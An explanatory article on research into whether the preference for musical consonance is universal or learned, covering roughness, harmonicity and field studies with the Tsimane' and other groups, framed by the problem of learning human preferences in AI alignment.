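# Universal and Learned Human Preferences: Evidence from Cross-Cultural Perception Research and Its Use in AI Alignment

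## What consonance is, and what it means to call a preference universal

Consonant combinations of musical notes sound pleasant or stable to Western listeners, while dissonant ones sound unpleasant or tense. Di Stefano, Large and Spence (2026), in *Embodied Responses to Harmony and (Poly)Rhythm*, trace the study of this contrast back to Pythagoras, who supposedly noticed in the sixth century BCE that two plucked strings sound good together when their lengths form a ratio of small whole numbers. Researchers still disagree about why. Some think the preference for consonance comes from how human hearing works, others think people learn it from the music around them, and many think it is a mixture of both.

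A version of the same dispute arises in artificial intelligence. A value learner is an AI system that infers what people want from their choices, ratings or behaviour, instead of following goals written by a programmer. When the people who supply the ratings agree, their preference may be shared by human beings in general or only by people who grew up as they did, and researchers can't tell which from the ratings alone. Pluralistic alignment, the project of designing AI to represent differing human preferences instead of averaging them into one, also needs a way to tell the preferences people share from those on which they differ. Musical intervals make a good test case for both because researchers can specify the sound exactly and measure what people hear separately from what they like.

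### Notes, ratios and harmonics

A musical note is a repeating vibration of the air. Its frequency is the number of repetitions per second, measured in hertz (Hz), and listeners hear a higher frequency as a higher pitch. An interval is the distance in pitch between two notes, and it depends on the ratio of their frequencies, not the difference. The steps from 200 Hz to 300 Hz and from 400 Hz to 600 Hz sound like the same interval because both have the ratio 3:2. Musicians call this interval a perfect fifth, and it separates the first "twinkle" from the second in "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star". The octave has the ratio 2:1 and the perfect fourth 4:3. The tritone, which Western listeners usually count as dissonant, has no simple ratio. Theorists often write it as 45:32, and on a modern piano it is exactly half an octave, a ratio of about 1.414.

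A sung or bowed note contains many frequencies at once. The lowest is the fundamental, and above it sit the harmonics, at two, three, four times the fundamental and so on (the fundamental itself counts as the first). Two notes together therefore bring two whole ladders of frequencies to the ear, and most of the physics of consonance lies in how the rungs line up. Take a lower note of 200 Hz and put a fifth or a tritone above it:

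| Note | Harmonics up to 1,200 Hz |
|---|---|
| Lower note, 200 Hz | 200, 400, 600, 800, 1,000, 1,200 |
| Perfect fifth above it, 300 Hz | 300, 600, 900, 1,200 |
| Tritone above it, about 283 Hz | 283, 566, 849, 1,131 |

The fifth shares harmonics at 600 Hz and 1,200 Hz with the lower note. Its other harmonics are at least 100 Hz from any of the lower note's, because every frequency in the first two rows is a multiple of 100. The tritone shares no harmonics with the lower note in this range. Its second harmonic, at 566 Hz, is 34 Hz from the lower note's 600 Hz, and its third, at 849 Hz, is 49 Hz from the lower note's 800 Hz.

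Near misses of this kind produce beating. Harrison and Pearce (2019), in *Simultaneous Consonance in Music Perception and Composition*, give the identity behind it, for two pure tones of equal strength:

$$\cos(2\pi f_1 t)+\cos(2\pi f_2 t)=2\cos(2\pi \bar{f} t)\cos(\pi \delta t)$$

Here $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the two frequencies, $\bar{f}$ is their average and $\delta$ is the difference between them. The left side describes the sound as two separate tones, and the right side describes the same sound as a single tone at the average frequency that swells and fades $\delta$ times a second. For the pair in the tritone, this is a tone at 583 Hz pulsing 34 times a second.

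The pulsing sounds different at different speeds. Tones at 440 and 442 Hz, an example from Di Stefano and colleagues, give two pulses a second, which listeners hear as a slow wavering in loudness and generally don't mind. Harrison and Pearce write that the fluctuation turns harsh at around 20 to 30 pulses a second. Researchers call this harshness roughness. The limits of the rough range are vague, but Di Stefano and colleagues put them at about 20 and 150 Hz. According to McBride (2025), in *Musical consonance*, Hermann von Helmholtz, the nineteenth-century physicist who built the first scientific theory of consonance on roughness, thought the effect was worst at 33 Hz. The tritone in the example pulses at almost exactly that rate.

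Whether a listener hears two tones or one pulsing tone depends on the anatomy of the inner ear. Sound vibrates a tapered membrane, and the hair cells at each place along it respond to a different, limited band of frequencies. Two frequencies within one band are hard to separate, so they beat. McBride puts the width of this band, called the critical bandwidth, at about 100 Hz for low notes and 400 to 500 Hz at 4,000 Hz. Roughness peaks when two tones are about a quarter of a bandwidth apart, so an interval's ratio alone does not determine how it sounds. The fundamentals of a major third (5:4) built on 100 Hz are 25 Hz apart, where roughness peaks. When the same third is built on 400 Hz, they are 100 Hz apart, and most of the roughness between them is gone. Harrison and Pearce suggest this may be why a major third can sound consonant at high pitches and dissonant in the bass.

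The other acoustic property that matters here is harmonicity, which is how closely all the frequencies in a sound fit a single series of harmonics. The fifth fits well because its frequencies (200, 300, 400, 600, 800, 900 Hz and so on) could all be harmonics of one note at 100 Hz, with a few missing. Listeners sometimes mistake a fifth for a single sound, an effect called fusion. The tritone fits badly because the highest frequency of which both notes are whole multiples is far too low to hear as a note (6.25 Hz for a ratio of 45:32 above 200 Hz).

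None of this requires exact ratios. A piano's fifth is slightly narrow, so the note a fifth above 200 Hz is about 299.7 Hz rather than 300, and the two harmonics near 600 Hz beat less than once a second. In *Perceptual fusion of musical notes by native Amazonians suggests universal representations* (2020), McPherson, Dolan and colleagues played intervals in both exact and piano tuning and found no difference in fusion or in pleasantness ratings.

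### Three explanations that fit the same ratings

Researchers have proposed many causes for the preference, but three carry most of the debate.

According to the learning account, people like what they have heard often. Repeated exposure raises liking for musical sounds, and Western music is full of octaves, fifths and major chords. It is less clear what listeners become familiar with. Harrison and Pearce list several candidates: an acoustic property such as harmonicity, Western scales, or individual chords.

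According to the roughness account, people dislike the harshness of fast beating, and consonant intervals are those with little of it. Part of the account's appeal is that it offers a reason for this dislike. Screams, infants' cries and the distress calls of many mammals are rough, so animals that found roughness alarming might have had an advantage.

The harmonicity account instead explains the preference as a liking for sounds that fit one harmonic series. Human voices are harmonic, and people use this to follow one speaker among several, which explains why harmonicity should be easy to notice. As Harrison and Pearce point out, it is less clear why anyone should enjoy it. Either people come to like it through long exposure to voices or music, in which case the account starts to merge with explanations based on learning, or natural selection favoured people who found voices attractive.

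For a Western listener, the three accounts almost always predict the same rating. In the 200 Hz example, the simple ratio that makes the fifth's harmonics coincide also removes the near misses that cause roughness, and the coinciding harmonics make the combined sound resemble one note. So an interval with high harmonicity usually has low roughness. Fifths are also much more common in Western music than exposed tritones, so the smooth, harmonic interval is also the more familiar one. A researcher who asks students in Boston or London to rate the two will find that they prefer the fifth but will learn very little about why.

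The history of music makes innate preferences harder to separate from learned ones. McBride describes a feedback loop in which a slight bias toward certain intervals would make musicians use them more, and heavier use would teach the next generation to like them more. But the loop could also start from something other than liking. Perhaps some intervals became common because they are easier to sing in tune, and people came to find them pleasant only after that.

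Lahdelma, Eerola and Armitage (2022) make the strongest case for familiarity in *Is Harmonicity a Misnomer for Cultural Familiarity in Consonance Preferences?*. Two of them had earlier tested a very simple model, which outputs one if a chord can be built from the notes of a major scale and zero if it can't. It predicted Western listeners' ratings as well as elaborate calculations of harmonicity did. The 2022 paper concludes that the "harmonicity" effect is largely knowledge of Western scales, and adds that the major third, a highly harmonic interval, came to be considered consonant in Western music only over time. Harrison and Pearce, after reanalysing ratings from more than 500 people in four studies, treat consonance as the combined effect of all three causes. McBride considers roughness the most promising line of work, but thinks the evidence cannot yet show how much each cause contributes.

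The scale result is a serious problem for the harmonicity account, but it doesn't refute it. If harmonicity shaped the major scale, then scale membership would predict ratings even for a listener who responded only to harmonicity. To settle which explanation is right, researchers need listeners who grew up with different music, or sounds in which roughness, harmonicity and familiarity vary independently, rather than more ratings of ordinary chords by Western listeners.

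### Four claims in one sentence

"People prefer consonance" can mean any of four things:

1. People can hear a difference between consonant and dissonant intervals.
2. People like the consonant ones better.
3. People everywhere like them better.
4. The liking is innate.

Writers often cite evidence for one of these claims as support for another, but each can be true while the next is false.

People can hear a difference between two sounds without preferring either, as most can with a violin and a cello. This also happens with consonance. McPherson and colleagues found that the Tsimane', an Indigenous people of the Bolivian Amazon, were like Americans in more often hearing two notes as one sound when their frequencies formed a simple ratio. Yet the Tsimane' rated these intervals and others equally pleasant.

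Roughness is the hardest case in which to separate what people hear from what they like, because of how researchers measured it. McBride points out that Helmholtz described rough tones as "jarring", and that the first psychological experiments on the subject asked people about dissonance, not roughness. If "rough" just means the range of beating that people find unpleasant, then people dislike roughness by definition, and saying so explains nothing. McBride suggests collecting separate judgements of roughness and dissonance from the same people to see how far they overlap. If roughness is a sensation in its own right, people should agree more about what is rough than about what is unpleasant.

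A liking or dislike can also be universal without being innate, if the experience that teaches it is universal. McBride's example is crying. Infants everywhere cry and scream, making rough sounds that go with pain and distress. A child could learn from this to dislike roughness in general, and since every child hears crying, even if only their own, the dislike would turn up in every society. A survey of all the world's adults could not distinguish this learned dislike from an innate one. Testing newborns would not fully settle the question either. *This sounds important*, an experiment on newborns' brain responses to consonant sounds, acknowledges that the early tuning it found may have developed in the womb.

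In the encyclopedia entry *Cultural Universals*, Singh (2025) names two ways a trait can become universal besides innate development. It can spread from one society to another, as domestic dogs did, or separate societies can arrive at the same solution independently. Both are possible for musical intervals, since recorded music has travelled widely and there are few ways to tune two strings so that they don't beat against each other.

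Conversely, people may have an innate bias and still override it. The best musical example comes from Lithuania, where women sing *Sutartinės*, part-songs in which the voices repeatedly clash on intervals slightly narrower than a major second (the distance between most neighbouring white keys on a piano). Near middle C, the fundamental frequencies of two such notes are about 25 Hz apart, which produces close to maximum roughness. The singers value the sound for its bell-like quality, and the name of the style comes from a verb meaning "to agree".

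*Culture influences conscious appraisal of, but not automatic aversion to, acoustically rough musical intervals* (Armitage, Lahdelma and colleagues, 2023) compared 24 of these singers with Lithuanian non-musicians, Western musicians and Western non-musicians. When asked directly, the singers rated the rough interval more positively than the other groups did. In a separate, indirect test, participants heard either the rough interval or a perfect fifth, then sorted a word such as "gentle" or "morgue" as positive or negative as fast as they could. They answered slightly faster, by 6 to 15 milliseconds on average, when the word matched the sound, counting the rough interval as negative and the fifth as positive. This advantage did not differ reliably between groups. The singers seem to have had the same automatic reaction to the rough interval as everyone else, even though they rated it more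 positively.

That is good evidence that one person can have both an automatic aversion and a considered liking. It is much weaker evidence that the aversion is innate, though the paper leans toward a physical basis in the ear. All four groups presumably grew up hearing mainstream Western music and could have learned the same quick reaction from it. With about two dozen people in each group, the study could also easily have missed a modest difference between groups.

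The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009) concludes that scientists have never agreed on a definition of "innate". The early ethologists, who studied animal behaviour in the mid-twentieth century, tested for innateness by rearing a songbird where it could not hear its own species. If it still sang the species' song, they considered the song innate. The psychologist Daniel Lehrman objected in 1953 that the test shows only that the bird did not need the experience the experimenter withheld, though it may well have needed others. For consonance, this suggests asking which experiences the preference requires, a more tractable question than whether it is innate or learned. A preference that develops in anyone who hears human voices differs a good deal from one that develops only in people who hear Western harmony, even if neither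 is strictly innate.

### Grades of universality, and who gets tested

Universality also comes in degrees. In *Psychological Universals*, the psychologists Ara Norenzayan and Steven Heine (2005) distinguish four grades by asking whether a psychological process exists in all cultures, whether people use it for the same purpose, and whether it is equally accessible everywhere, meaning that people draw on it equally readily. The right-hand column of the table below applies their scheme to consonance.

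| Grade | What it requires | What it would mean for consonance |
|---|---|---|
| Nonuniversal | The process is absent from some cultures | Some peoples do not respond to the contrast at all |
| Existential universal | It exists in all cultures, though its use and accessibility may differ | Everyone can respond to the contrast, but one tradition ends songs on smooth intervals and another on rough ones |
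| Functional universal | It exists and serves the same purpose everywhere, though more readily in some places | Smooth intervals signal rest or agreement everywhere, strongly in some places and faintly in others |
| Accessibility universal | It exists, serves the same purpose and is equally accessible everywhere | The response is the same everywhere, in use and in strength |

The grades help because perception and liking can fall into different ones. Sensitivity to roughness might exist in all cultures and still not serve a common purpose, since the Lithuanian singers use rough intervals to convey the concord that Western composers convey with smooth ones. Armitage and colleagues list similar singing styles in the Balkans, Papua New Guinea, Nepal, Afghanistan, Ethiopia and Indonesia.

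Placing a preference on this scale requires data from many kinds of people, which psychology has mostly lacked. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2009), in *The Weirdest People in the World*, cite a count of the people studied in leading journals across six fields of psychology between 2003 and 2007. Of these, 96% came from Western industrialised countries, which hold about 12% of the world's population, and 68% from the United States alone. Many were psychology undergraduates. Henrich and colleagues call this group WEIRD, short for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.

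Henrich and colleagues accept generalising from a narrow sample if there is good evidence that people vary little on the trait, or reason to think the sample sits near the middle of the human range. But they argue that researchers seldom check either condition, and that where comparisons exist, WEIRD people are often at one end of the range. They rely on the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their tips. In data from 16 societies gathered in the 1960s, American undergraduates needed one line to be about a fifth longer before the two looked equal, while San foragers of the Kalahari barely saw the illusion, if at all. The usual explanation is that growing up among rectangular rooms makes people more susceptible to it. Dorsa Amir and Chaz Firestone dispute this explanation in *Is Visual Perception WEIRD?* (2025), partly because other animals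 see the illusion too. Singh gives a less contested example. The "Big Five" dimensions of personality replicate well in wealthy industrialised populations, but among the Tsimane' personality traits cluster along two dimensions.

For consonance, recruiting from more countries only partly solves the problem. A student in Seoul and a student in São Paulo have both heard thousands of hours of music built on Western chords, so if they agree, it may be because they heard the same songs. McBride names this as one of the two main weaknesses of cross-cultural work on consonance. The other is that musical traditions often resembled one another before recordings spread. Studies therefore need listeners who differ in their exposure to Western music rather than in their nationality. The most informative listeners are people who have heard very little Western music, and most of them live in places that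 are slow and expensive to reach.

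## Field experiments with people who have heard little Western music

Researchers studying people who have heard little Western music have most often worked with the Tsimane', who farm and forage in lowland Bolivia, in villages along the Maniqui River and around the town of San Borja. Anthropologists call a community that lives this way, in small settlements, a small-scale society.

The Tsimane' have heard little Western music. Their own music has no harmony, and their traditional songs are for one singer. Josh McDermott, a neuroscientist at MIT, and three colleagues interviewed ten Tsimane' musicians, who consistently said that only one person performs at a time. The researchers doubted this at first, so they asked pairs of musicians to perform at the same time. Most were reluctant, though they were eager to sing solo songs for each other, and the few who tried performing together could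 not coordinate.

Because Tsimane' music lacks harmony, Tsimane' listeners have had little chance to learn a taste for simultaneous notes of any kind, smooth or rough. This avoids a problem with the Lithuanian *Sutartinės* singers, whose ratings combine any initial bias with the effects of years spent learning to value rough intervals.

### Rating chords in Bolivia and the United States

McDermott's team published its first results in 2016. The 64 Tsimane' in the first of its two studies came from Santa Maria, a village without electricity or tap water that the researchers could reach only by canoe. The team compared them with 26 residents of San Borja, 24 residents of La Paz, Bolivia's capital, and 48 Americans. Of the Americans, 23 had played an instrument for at least two years and 25 had little or no musical experience. Each person listened over headphones and rated every sound out loud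 on a four-point scale, from strong liking to strong dislike. The experimenter could not hear the sounds, so could not hint at an answer.

The consonant chords were the major third, the perfect fourth, the perfect fifth and the major triad (C, E and G together). The dissonant ones were the minor and major second, the tritone, the major seventh and the augmented triad (C, E and G sharp). The Americans strongly preferred the consonant chords, musicians more than non-musicians. People in La Paz and San Borja also preferred them, but less strongly. The Tsimane' rated the two kinds as equally pleasant, whether the notes came from a synthesiser or a singer. For example, they liked C with F sharp (a tritone) as much as C with G (a fifth), according to MIT's announcement of the results.

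The team also played single tones whose frequencies either fitted one harmonic series or departed from it. The Americans preferred the harmonic tones, and listeners in La Paz had a weaker preference for them. Neither the Tsimane' nor the townspeople of San Borja showed any preference, although the townspeople did like consonant chords. One would expect the townspeople's results if people first come to like the chords they hear and only later extend that liking to harmonic sounds in general. But these results come from a single group of 26, and the experiment could easily have missed a weak preference for harmonic tones.

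To check whether the Tsimane' had misunderstood the task or simply don't rate sounds the way Americans do, the researchers played recordings of people laughing and gasping. All five groups preferred the laughs to about the same degree. The researchers also tested roughness by playing the same two close frequencies either to one ear, where they beat, or to separate ears, where they hardly beat. All five groups preferred the smoother version, with less beating, to about the same degree. The Tsimane' showed this preference even though the sounds were electronic and unfamiliar, and even though it was the smallest of all the preferences measured in the Americans.

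The Tsimane' dislike roughness, and dissonant chords are rougher than consonant ones, yet the Tsimane' didn't dislike the dissonant chords. The team's explanation is that musical sounds are in practice not very rough. The design of the chords makes this plausible. Only two of the five dissonant chords, the minor and major seconds, had fundamentals close enough to beat strongly. In the other three, the tritone, major seventh and augmented triad, most of the roughness came from upper harmonics that were close in frequency but not identical. The team had made these harmonics faint, as they are in many instruments. Each doubling of frequency cut the level by 14 decibels, so the second harmonic had about a fifth of the fundamental's amplitude.

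A second study, with 50 Tsimane' from five other villages and 47 musically experienced Americans, tested this directly. Listeners heard pairs of pure tones, which have no upper harmonics, between zero and eight semitones apart (a semitone is the step from one piano key to the next). Both groups disliked roughness. They gave lower ratings when the two tones went to the same ear than when they went to different ears, but only at one and two semitones, where beating is strong. When the tones went to different ears, which removes the beating, the Americans still gave lower ratings to seconds (one and two semitones) and the tritone (six), but the Tsimane' ratings no longer varied reliably with the interval.

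This study also addressed the objection that isolated chords mean nothing to people who don't use chords. The researchers recorded two Tsimane' singers repeating phrases of songs they knew well, then shifted one repetition up or down in pitch and laid it over the other, so that each singer seemed to harmonise with their own voice. The Americans, who had never heard these songs, preferred the consonant versions, but the Tsimane' showed no preference between consonant and dissonant versions. The Tsimane' did consistently like some song phrases more than others, so they were listening and had preferences about the music.

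The Tsimane' did prefer wide two-note chords to narrow ones, which nobody has explained. The correlation between interval width and rating was 0.94 for synthetic notes and 0.81 for sung ones, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. American ratings showed no such pattern. Dislike of roughness might explain the low ratings for the narrowest intervals, but a correlation this strong suggests that ratings kept rising among wide intervals, whose fundamentals don't beat.

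The remaining possibility was that the Tsimane' had no preference because they could not hear the difference between consonant and dissonant chords. To test this, the researchers played the first six harmonics of a tone and asked whether listeners heard one sound or two. On some trials they raised the even-numbered harmonics by 12%, which makes Western listeners hear a second, clashing note. On others they started those harmonics 150 milliseconds early. The Tsimane' did worse than the Americans at spotting the second sound but far better than chance in both conditions. The team then compared the best third of the Tsimane' with the worst third of the Americans, two groups of 16 whose performance was nearly equal. The Americans still preferred consonant chords and the Tsimane' still had no preference. This is the best evidence in the 2016 work that hearing the contrast is not enough to produce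 a preference for consonance, because the two groups heard it about equally well.

These results count against two versions of the harmonicity account. If people came to like harmonic sounds through long exposure to voices, the Tsimane' should like them too, since they have heard voices all their lives. They should also like them if natural selection made harmonic sounds attractive to everyone, unless the attraction needs some further experience to bring it out. The remaining explanation is exposure to music that contains consonant harmony, which is how the team interpreted its results.

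### One sound or two

The mistuned tones were not real musical intervals, so the 2016 work left open whether the Tsimane' hear fifths and octaves as special. McPherson, McDermott and colleagues tested this by measuring fusion. They played two notes at once and asked whether the listener heard one sound or two. Someone with no experience of harmony might hear notes as more separate the further apart they are, so the researchers chose intervals that alternate between consonant and dissonant as they grow wider: major second, third, fourth, tritone, fifth, major seventh, octave, minor ninth. Fusion would fall steadily along this list if it depended only on distance, but would rise and fall if it depended on simple frequency ratios.

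Listeners judged whether they heard one sound or two. They were 28 non-musicians from Boston and 31 Tsimane' from villages without electricity or phone reception. With pairs of synthetic notes, both groups heard the octave as one sound most often, and fused the octave, fifth and fourth more often than the dissonant intervals closest to them in size. The Tsimane' were more likely overall to report one sound when there were two. But both groups nearly always got the number right with recordings of one or two people speaking Tsimane', so they had understood the question.

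The same people then rated the same intervals for pleasantness. Cohen's d expresses the size of a difference as the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large. Differences in the table are between consonant and dissonant intervals, except in the last row.

| Measure | Boston | Tsimane' |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion, synthetic notes | 1.41 | 0.69 |
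| Fusion, sung notes | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| Pleasantness, synthetic notes | 1.21 | 0.10 |
| Pleasantness, sung notes | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| Pleasantness, smooth against rough tones | 0.75 | 1.47 |

With sung notes, consonance affected fusion more among Tsimane' listeners than among Boston listeners, but had almost exactly zero effect on the Tsimane' listeners' liking. Di Stefano and colleagues cite the 2016 results as a reason to distinguish sensitivity to a sound from liking it. The fusion experiment supports this distinction more directly because it measures both with the same intervals and the same listeners.

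Westerners might like consonant intervals because those intervals fuse, and the Tsimane' might just not have learned to enjoy fusion. McPherson and colleagues tested the link between fusion and preference online in another 100 Western non-musicians. Averaged over people, more fused intervals tended to be more pleasant, with a correlation of 0.85. There were consistent exceptions, since the octave fused most but was not the most pleasant, and thirds were well liked despite fusing less. If fusion explained the preference, the people for whom consonance made the biggest difference to fusion should also have preferred consonance most, but across individuals the correlation was 0.01. The fusion scores were only moderately repeatable (0.49 between two halves of the experiment, against 0.85 for preference), and this noise could have hidden a real link, though probably not a strong one.

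The perception is shared in a fairly specific sense, and even among Westerners it doesn't produce the liking in any simple way. The perception might still shape music. McPherson and colleagues suggest that if the Tsimane' took up singing together, they could use fusion to tell when they had hit a simple ratio, which would make those intervals easier to sing reliably. That could start the feedback loop McBride describes without anyone liking those intervals at first.

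Some aspects of how people hear harmonic sounds also differ between cultures. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, Americans who sang back a melody outside their vocal range shifted it by whole octaves. The Tsimane' kept the distances between the notes but did not shift the melody by whole octaves. They fuse two notes an octave apart when the notes sound together, but apparently don't hear them as similar when one follows the other.

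### As the villages change

All of this evidence comes from comparing the Tsimane' with other peoples, who also differ from them in diet, schooling, language and much else. A more convincing test would be to compare the Tsimane' with one another. This became possible as the Bolivian government extended roads, schools and electricity into the region. Mara, one of the villages in the fusion study, got solar panels and phone service between 2019 and 2021.

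In 2025 McPherson-McNato (the McPherson of the fusion study), Undurraga and colleagues reported a test of this kind in *Preferences for consonance are evident in Indigenous Amazonians*. They wrote 16 questions about contact with the outside world, four on each of these topics: time spent in towns and distance from them; work, trade, schooling and Spanish; electricity, television, phones and radio; and church attendance, hymns, singing and playing. They scaled each answer from 0 to 1 and added them up to give each person a score from 0 to 16 for what they call global integration. They did not ask directly how much Western music people had heard, because they did not trust the answers to be accurate.

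The researchers split the 107 villagers in the analysis at the median score of 6.08, into 52 less integrated people, who averaged 4.2, and 55 more integrated people, who averaged 8.1. They chose the questions and the split before collecting the data and registered them publicly, so they could not try several dividing lines and report the one that gave the result they wanted. They also tested 26 Tsimane' who had moved to San Borja and scored 10.7 on average. The three other groups were 42 San Borja residents, 28 people in the city of Santa Cruz and 32 in Boston.

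The table lists the villagers' results. Each p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed, and researchers conventionally call values below 0.05 statistically significant.

| Contrast | Less integrated | More integrated | Difference between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consonant and dissonant intervals | No clear preference (p = 0.32) | Small preference (p = 0.03) | Not significant (p = 0.31) |
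| Consonant and dissonant chords | No clear preference (p = 0.09) | Small preference (p = 0.04) | Not significant (p = 0.60) |
| Harmonic and inharmonic tones | No clear preference (p = 0.19) | Preference (p < 0.001) | Significant (p = 0.0003) |
| Smooth and rough tones | Preference (p < 0.0001) | Preference (p < 0.0001) | Not significant (p = 0.99) |

The paper's title says that preferences for consonance are evident in Tsimane' with higher, but not lower, integration. That accurately describes the first three columns, but they don't show that integration goes with preference. Two groups can have nearly the same average preference and still fall on opposite sides of the 0.05 threshold, with p-values of 0.04 and 0.09. To show a link with integration, the preference itself has to differ reliably between the groups, which statisticians call an interaction. The last column tests for this, and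 for intervals and chords there was no reliable difference. McPherson-McNato and colleagues say so in their methods, and call the differences between the two groups subtle.

They reply that the pattern appeared in all three experiments related to consonance, and had also appeared in a pilot study of 99 villagers in 2018. This gives the pattern some support, but the three experiments used the same people, so they are not independent confirmations, and the pilot agreed only in part. As in the later study, only the more integrated villagers preferred consonant intervals and chords, and the difference between the groups was not significant for intervals. But the pilot found no preference for harmonic tones in either group, and harmonic tones were the one contrast with a clear interaction in the later study. Both groups also preferred laughs to gasps, but to different degrees, so integration may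 change how people respond to the task as well as how they respond to music. The two groups' practically identical responses to roughness are some evidence against this.

The Tsimane' who live in town give stronger support for the role of exposure to music. They clearly preferred consonant intervals (p < 0.0001), and their language and upbringing are closer to the villagers' than those of people in La Paz or Boston. But they chose to move, or came with someone who did, and many are teachers, construction workers or members of the Tsimane' Council. They also heard the instructions in Spanish, whereas the villagers heard them in Tsimane'. The preference grows from village to town to city, as it did in 2016, and this gradient is the most secure part of the finding. Exposure to music is the most likely explanation, but not the only one, because schooling and experience with tests also increase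 from village to town to city.

Researchers also can't tell from the index which kind of exposure matters. Splitting the villagers by their answers to the economic questions alone gave much the same result as splitting them by their answers on radio, church and singing, because people who score high on one set tend to score high on the other. A study that followed the same villagers for years and recorded what music they heard and when could better distinguish the effects of each kind of exposure.

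McPherson-McNato and colleagues warn that if contact with global culture changes what people like, a survey done today will find more agreement than one done 30 years ago, and researchers may attribute to human nature what radio and hymns brought about. An AI system that spread one style of music and then asked its listeners what they liked would make a learned preference look universal in the same way. Findings about isolated groups therefore need dates. For example, the Tsimane' villagers tested in 2011 and 2015 were indifferent to consonance, but their grandchildren may not be.

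### Papua New Guinea, Pakistan and Cameroon

All this evidence comes from one people, tested by one group of laboratories. In 2019 a separate team worked in the Uruwa River Valley, in the mountains of Papua New Guinea, where traditional songs have one melody and no chords. Their study, *Evidence for a universal association of auditory roughness with musical stability* (Milne, Smit and colleagues, 2023), focused on stability instead of liking. Liking, they argue, depends on taste, and people in some traditions seek out dissonance because they enjoy it. A more basic contrast may be whether a chord sounds stable, as though the music could stop there, or unstable, as though something has to follow. The best word for "stable" in Nungon, the local language, was *burettak*, "finished".

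On each trial a listener heard two chords, then the same two in reverse order, and said which version was finished. The researchers compared church-goers, who sing hymns built on Western chords, with people who had not attended church and had heard such music only sporadically for at least seven years. They also tested musicians and non-musicians in Sydney. They computed each chord's roughness and harmonicity from the audio, not from its name, because chords with the same name can be smooth or rough depending on the instrument and the pitch.

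In every group, listeners tended to call a version finished when it ended on the smoother chord, but the strength of this tendency varied widely. If the final chord was five standard deviations smoother than the one before, about the largest gap in most of the stimuli, the fitted model predicts that listeners would choose that version 66% of the time in the group with least exposure, 81% among Sydney non-musicians and 99% among Sydney musicians. Guessing would give 50%. Harmonicity had a clear effect only among the Sydney musicians, and none of the three groups in Papua New Guinea treated harmonic chords as more finished.

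Milne and colleagues and McDermott's team both found that people with little exposure to harmony respond to roughness and don't favour harmonicity, although Milne and colleagues present their results as different. The Uruwa study adds that roughness may suggest tension or incompleteness to listeners as well as displease them. In Norenzayan and Heine's terms, that would move the response from an existential universal toward a functional one.

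There is rather little evidence, however, for the word "universal" in the title. The analysis included only 22 people from the group with the least exposure to Western music. They had heard few hymns for seven years, but many were old enough to have heard them before that, and one village had a Lutheran church until 2011. The researchers also discarded 27% of the blocks of trials in the valley because people had answered "one" every time, "two" every time or alternated, although including these blocks changed little. When the team sorted the chords by name, the least-exposed group did not rate a semitone, one of the roughest intervals, as less finished than two voices on the same note. Milne and colleagues rightly reply that names conceal differences in the actual sound, but the effect of roughness would be more convincing if it appeared in such a rough interval.

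Imre Lahdelma and Tuomas Eerola, two of the researchers who compared *Sutartinės* singers with other listeners, had earlier worked with George Athanasopoulos among the Kalash and the Khow, peoples of remote north-west Pakistan, and published the results in 2021. According to Armitage and colleagues' summary, the team avoided translated rating scales by using pictures and having listeners choose directly between chords. Both British and Pakistani listeners disliked a chromatic cluster, a chord made of neighbouring semitones that is far rougher than anything in the Tsimane' chord tests. Only the British listeners preferred the major triad. The result is again a shared dislike of roughness without a shared liking for consonance, this time with a different method and on a different continent.

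A finding from Cameroon seems to conflict with these results. In 2009 Thomas Fritz and colleagues reported playing recordings of Mafa and Western music to German listeners and to the Mafa, a farming people in the country's northern mountains. They played each recording in its original form and in an altered form, which combined the original with simultaneous pitch-shifted copies and was dissonant throughout. Both groups preferred the originals, and many writers have cited this as evidence that a preference for consonance is universal.

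The altered recordings were also very rough. Shifting a copy by a semitone adds a 466 Hz tone to every 440 Hz tone, and the two beat 26 times a second. A shift of two semitones produces 54 beats a second. Both rates are well inside the range that sounds rough, and the beating affects every note of the piece and its harmonics. If the Mafa dislike roughness as the Tsimane', the Kalash and the Khow do, they would prefer the originals even if they were indifferent to consonance as such, and the Mafa and Tsimane' findings would reflect the same reaction.

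That is probably most of the explanation, but one result doesn't fit it. In a test quite close to Fritz's, McDermott's team laid a pitch-shifted copy of a Tsimane' song over the original, sometimes only one or two semitones away. Yet the ratings of the Tsimane' did not vary consistently with the interval. Perhaps a single added voice wavers, and so beats too unevenly to be unpleasant, while several copies of a whole ensemble produce a thick, constant roughness. Or perhaps the Mafa objected to something else, such as the blurring of a familiar tune. Deciding between these explanations would require playing the Mafa recordings that were dissonant without being rough, for example with the original in one ear and the shifted copy in the other. The Fritz experiment can't distinguish between them, so it isn't evidence for a universal liking of consonance.

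### What the ratings measure

Critics of the Tsimane' studies have questioned what listeners were asked, the sounds they heard, the statistics and the conclusion. Villagers heard the instructions through interpreters, and the Tsimane' word for liking a sound may not mean the same as "pleasant". But the Tsimane' ranked the control sounds (laughs, gasps and rough tones) as Americans do, so the word must have something to do with pleasantness. The controls can't show, however, that pleasantness is the aspect of consonance most likely to be shared. McPherson-McNato and colleagues accept that consonance has several aspects, and say they chose pleasantness because it is easy to explain to untrained listeners and they were confident that it translates well.

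Some evidence suggests that the choice of question matters. Milne and colleagues cite earlier work in which listeners' musical culture influenced ratings of tension less than ratings of pleasantness or preference. But Armitage and colleagues describe a 1976 study in which North Indian listeners rated dissonant intervals as much less tense than Canadians did, in keeping with the freer use of those intervals in North Indian classical music. No one has asked the same isolated listeners about both pleasantness and stability, so a comparison between Bolivia and Papua New Guinea can't separate the effect of the question from differences between the listeners.

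Reaction-time experiments don't depend on how a rating question is worded, because the listener never rates the sound. On the word-sorting task, the *Sutartinės* singers reacted to the rough interval much as the other three groups did, although they rated it more highly. Earlier experiments of this type with Western listeners found the effect with seconds, whose fundamentals beat, and not with the major seventh, which is dissonant but much less rough. Lahdelma and colleagues also point out that musical training is associated with differences in what people say about dissonance but not in these quick reactions. These findings fit the field results well and suggest that roughness produces the quick reaction, while other aspects of dissonance depend on learning.

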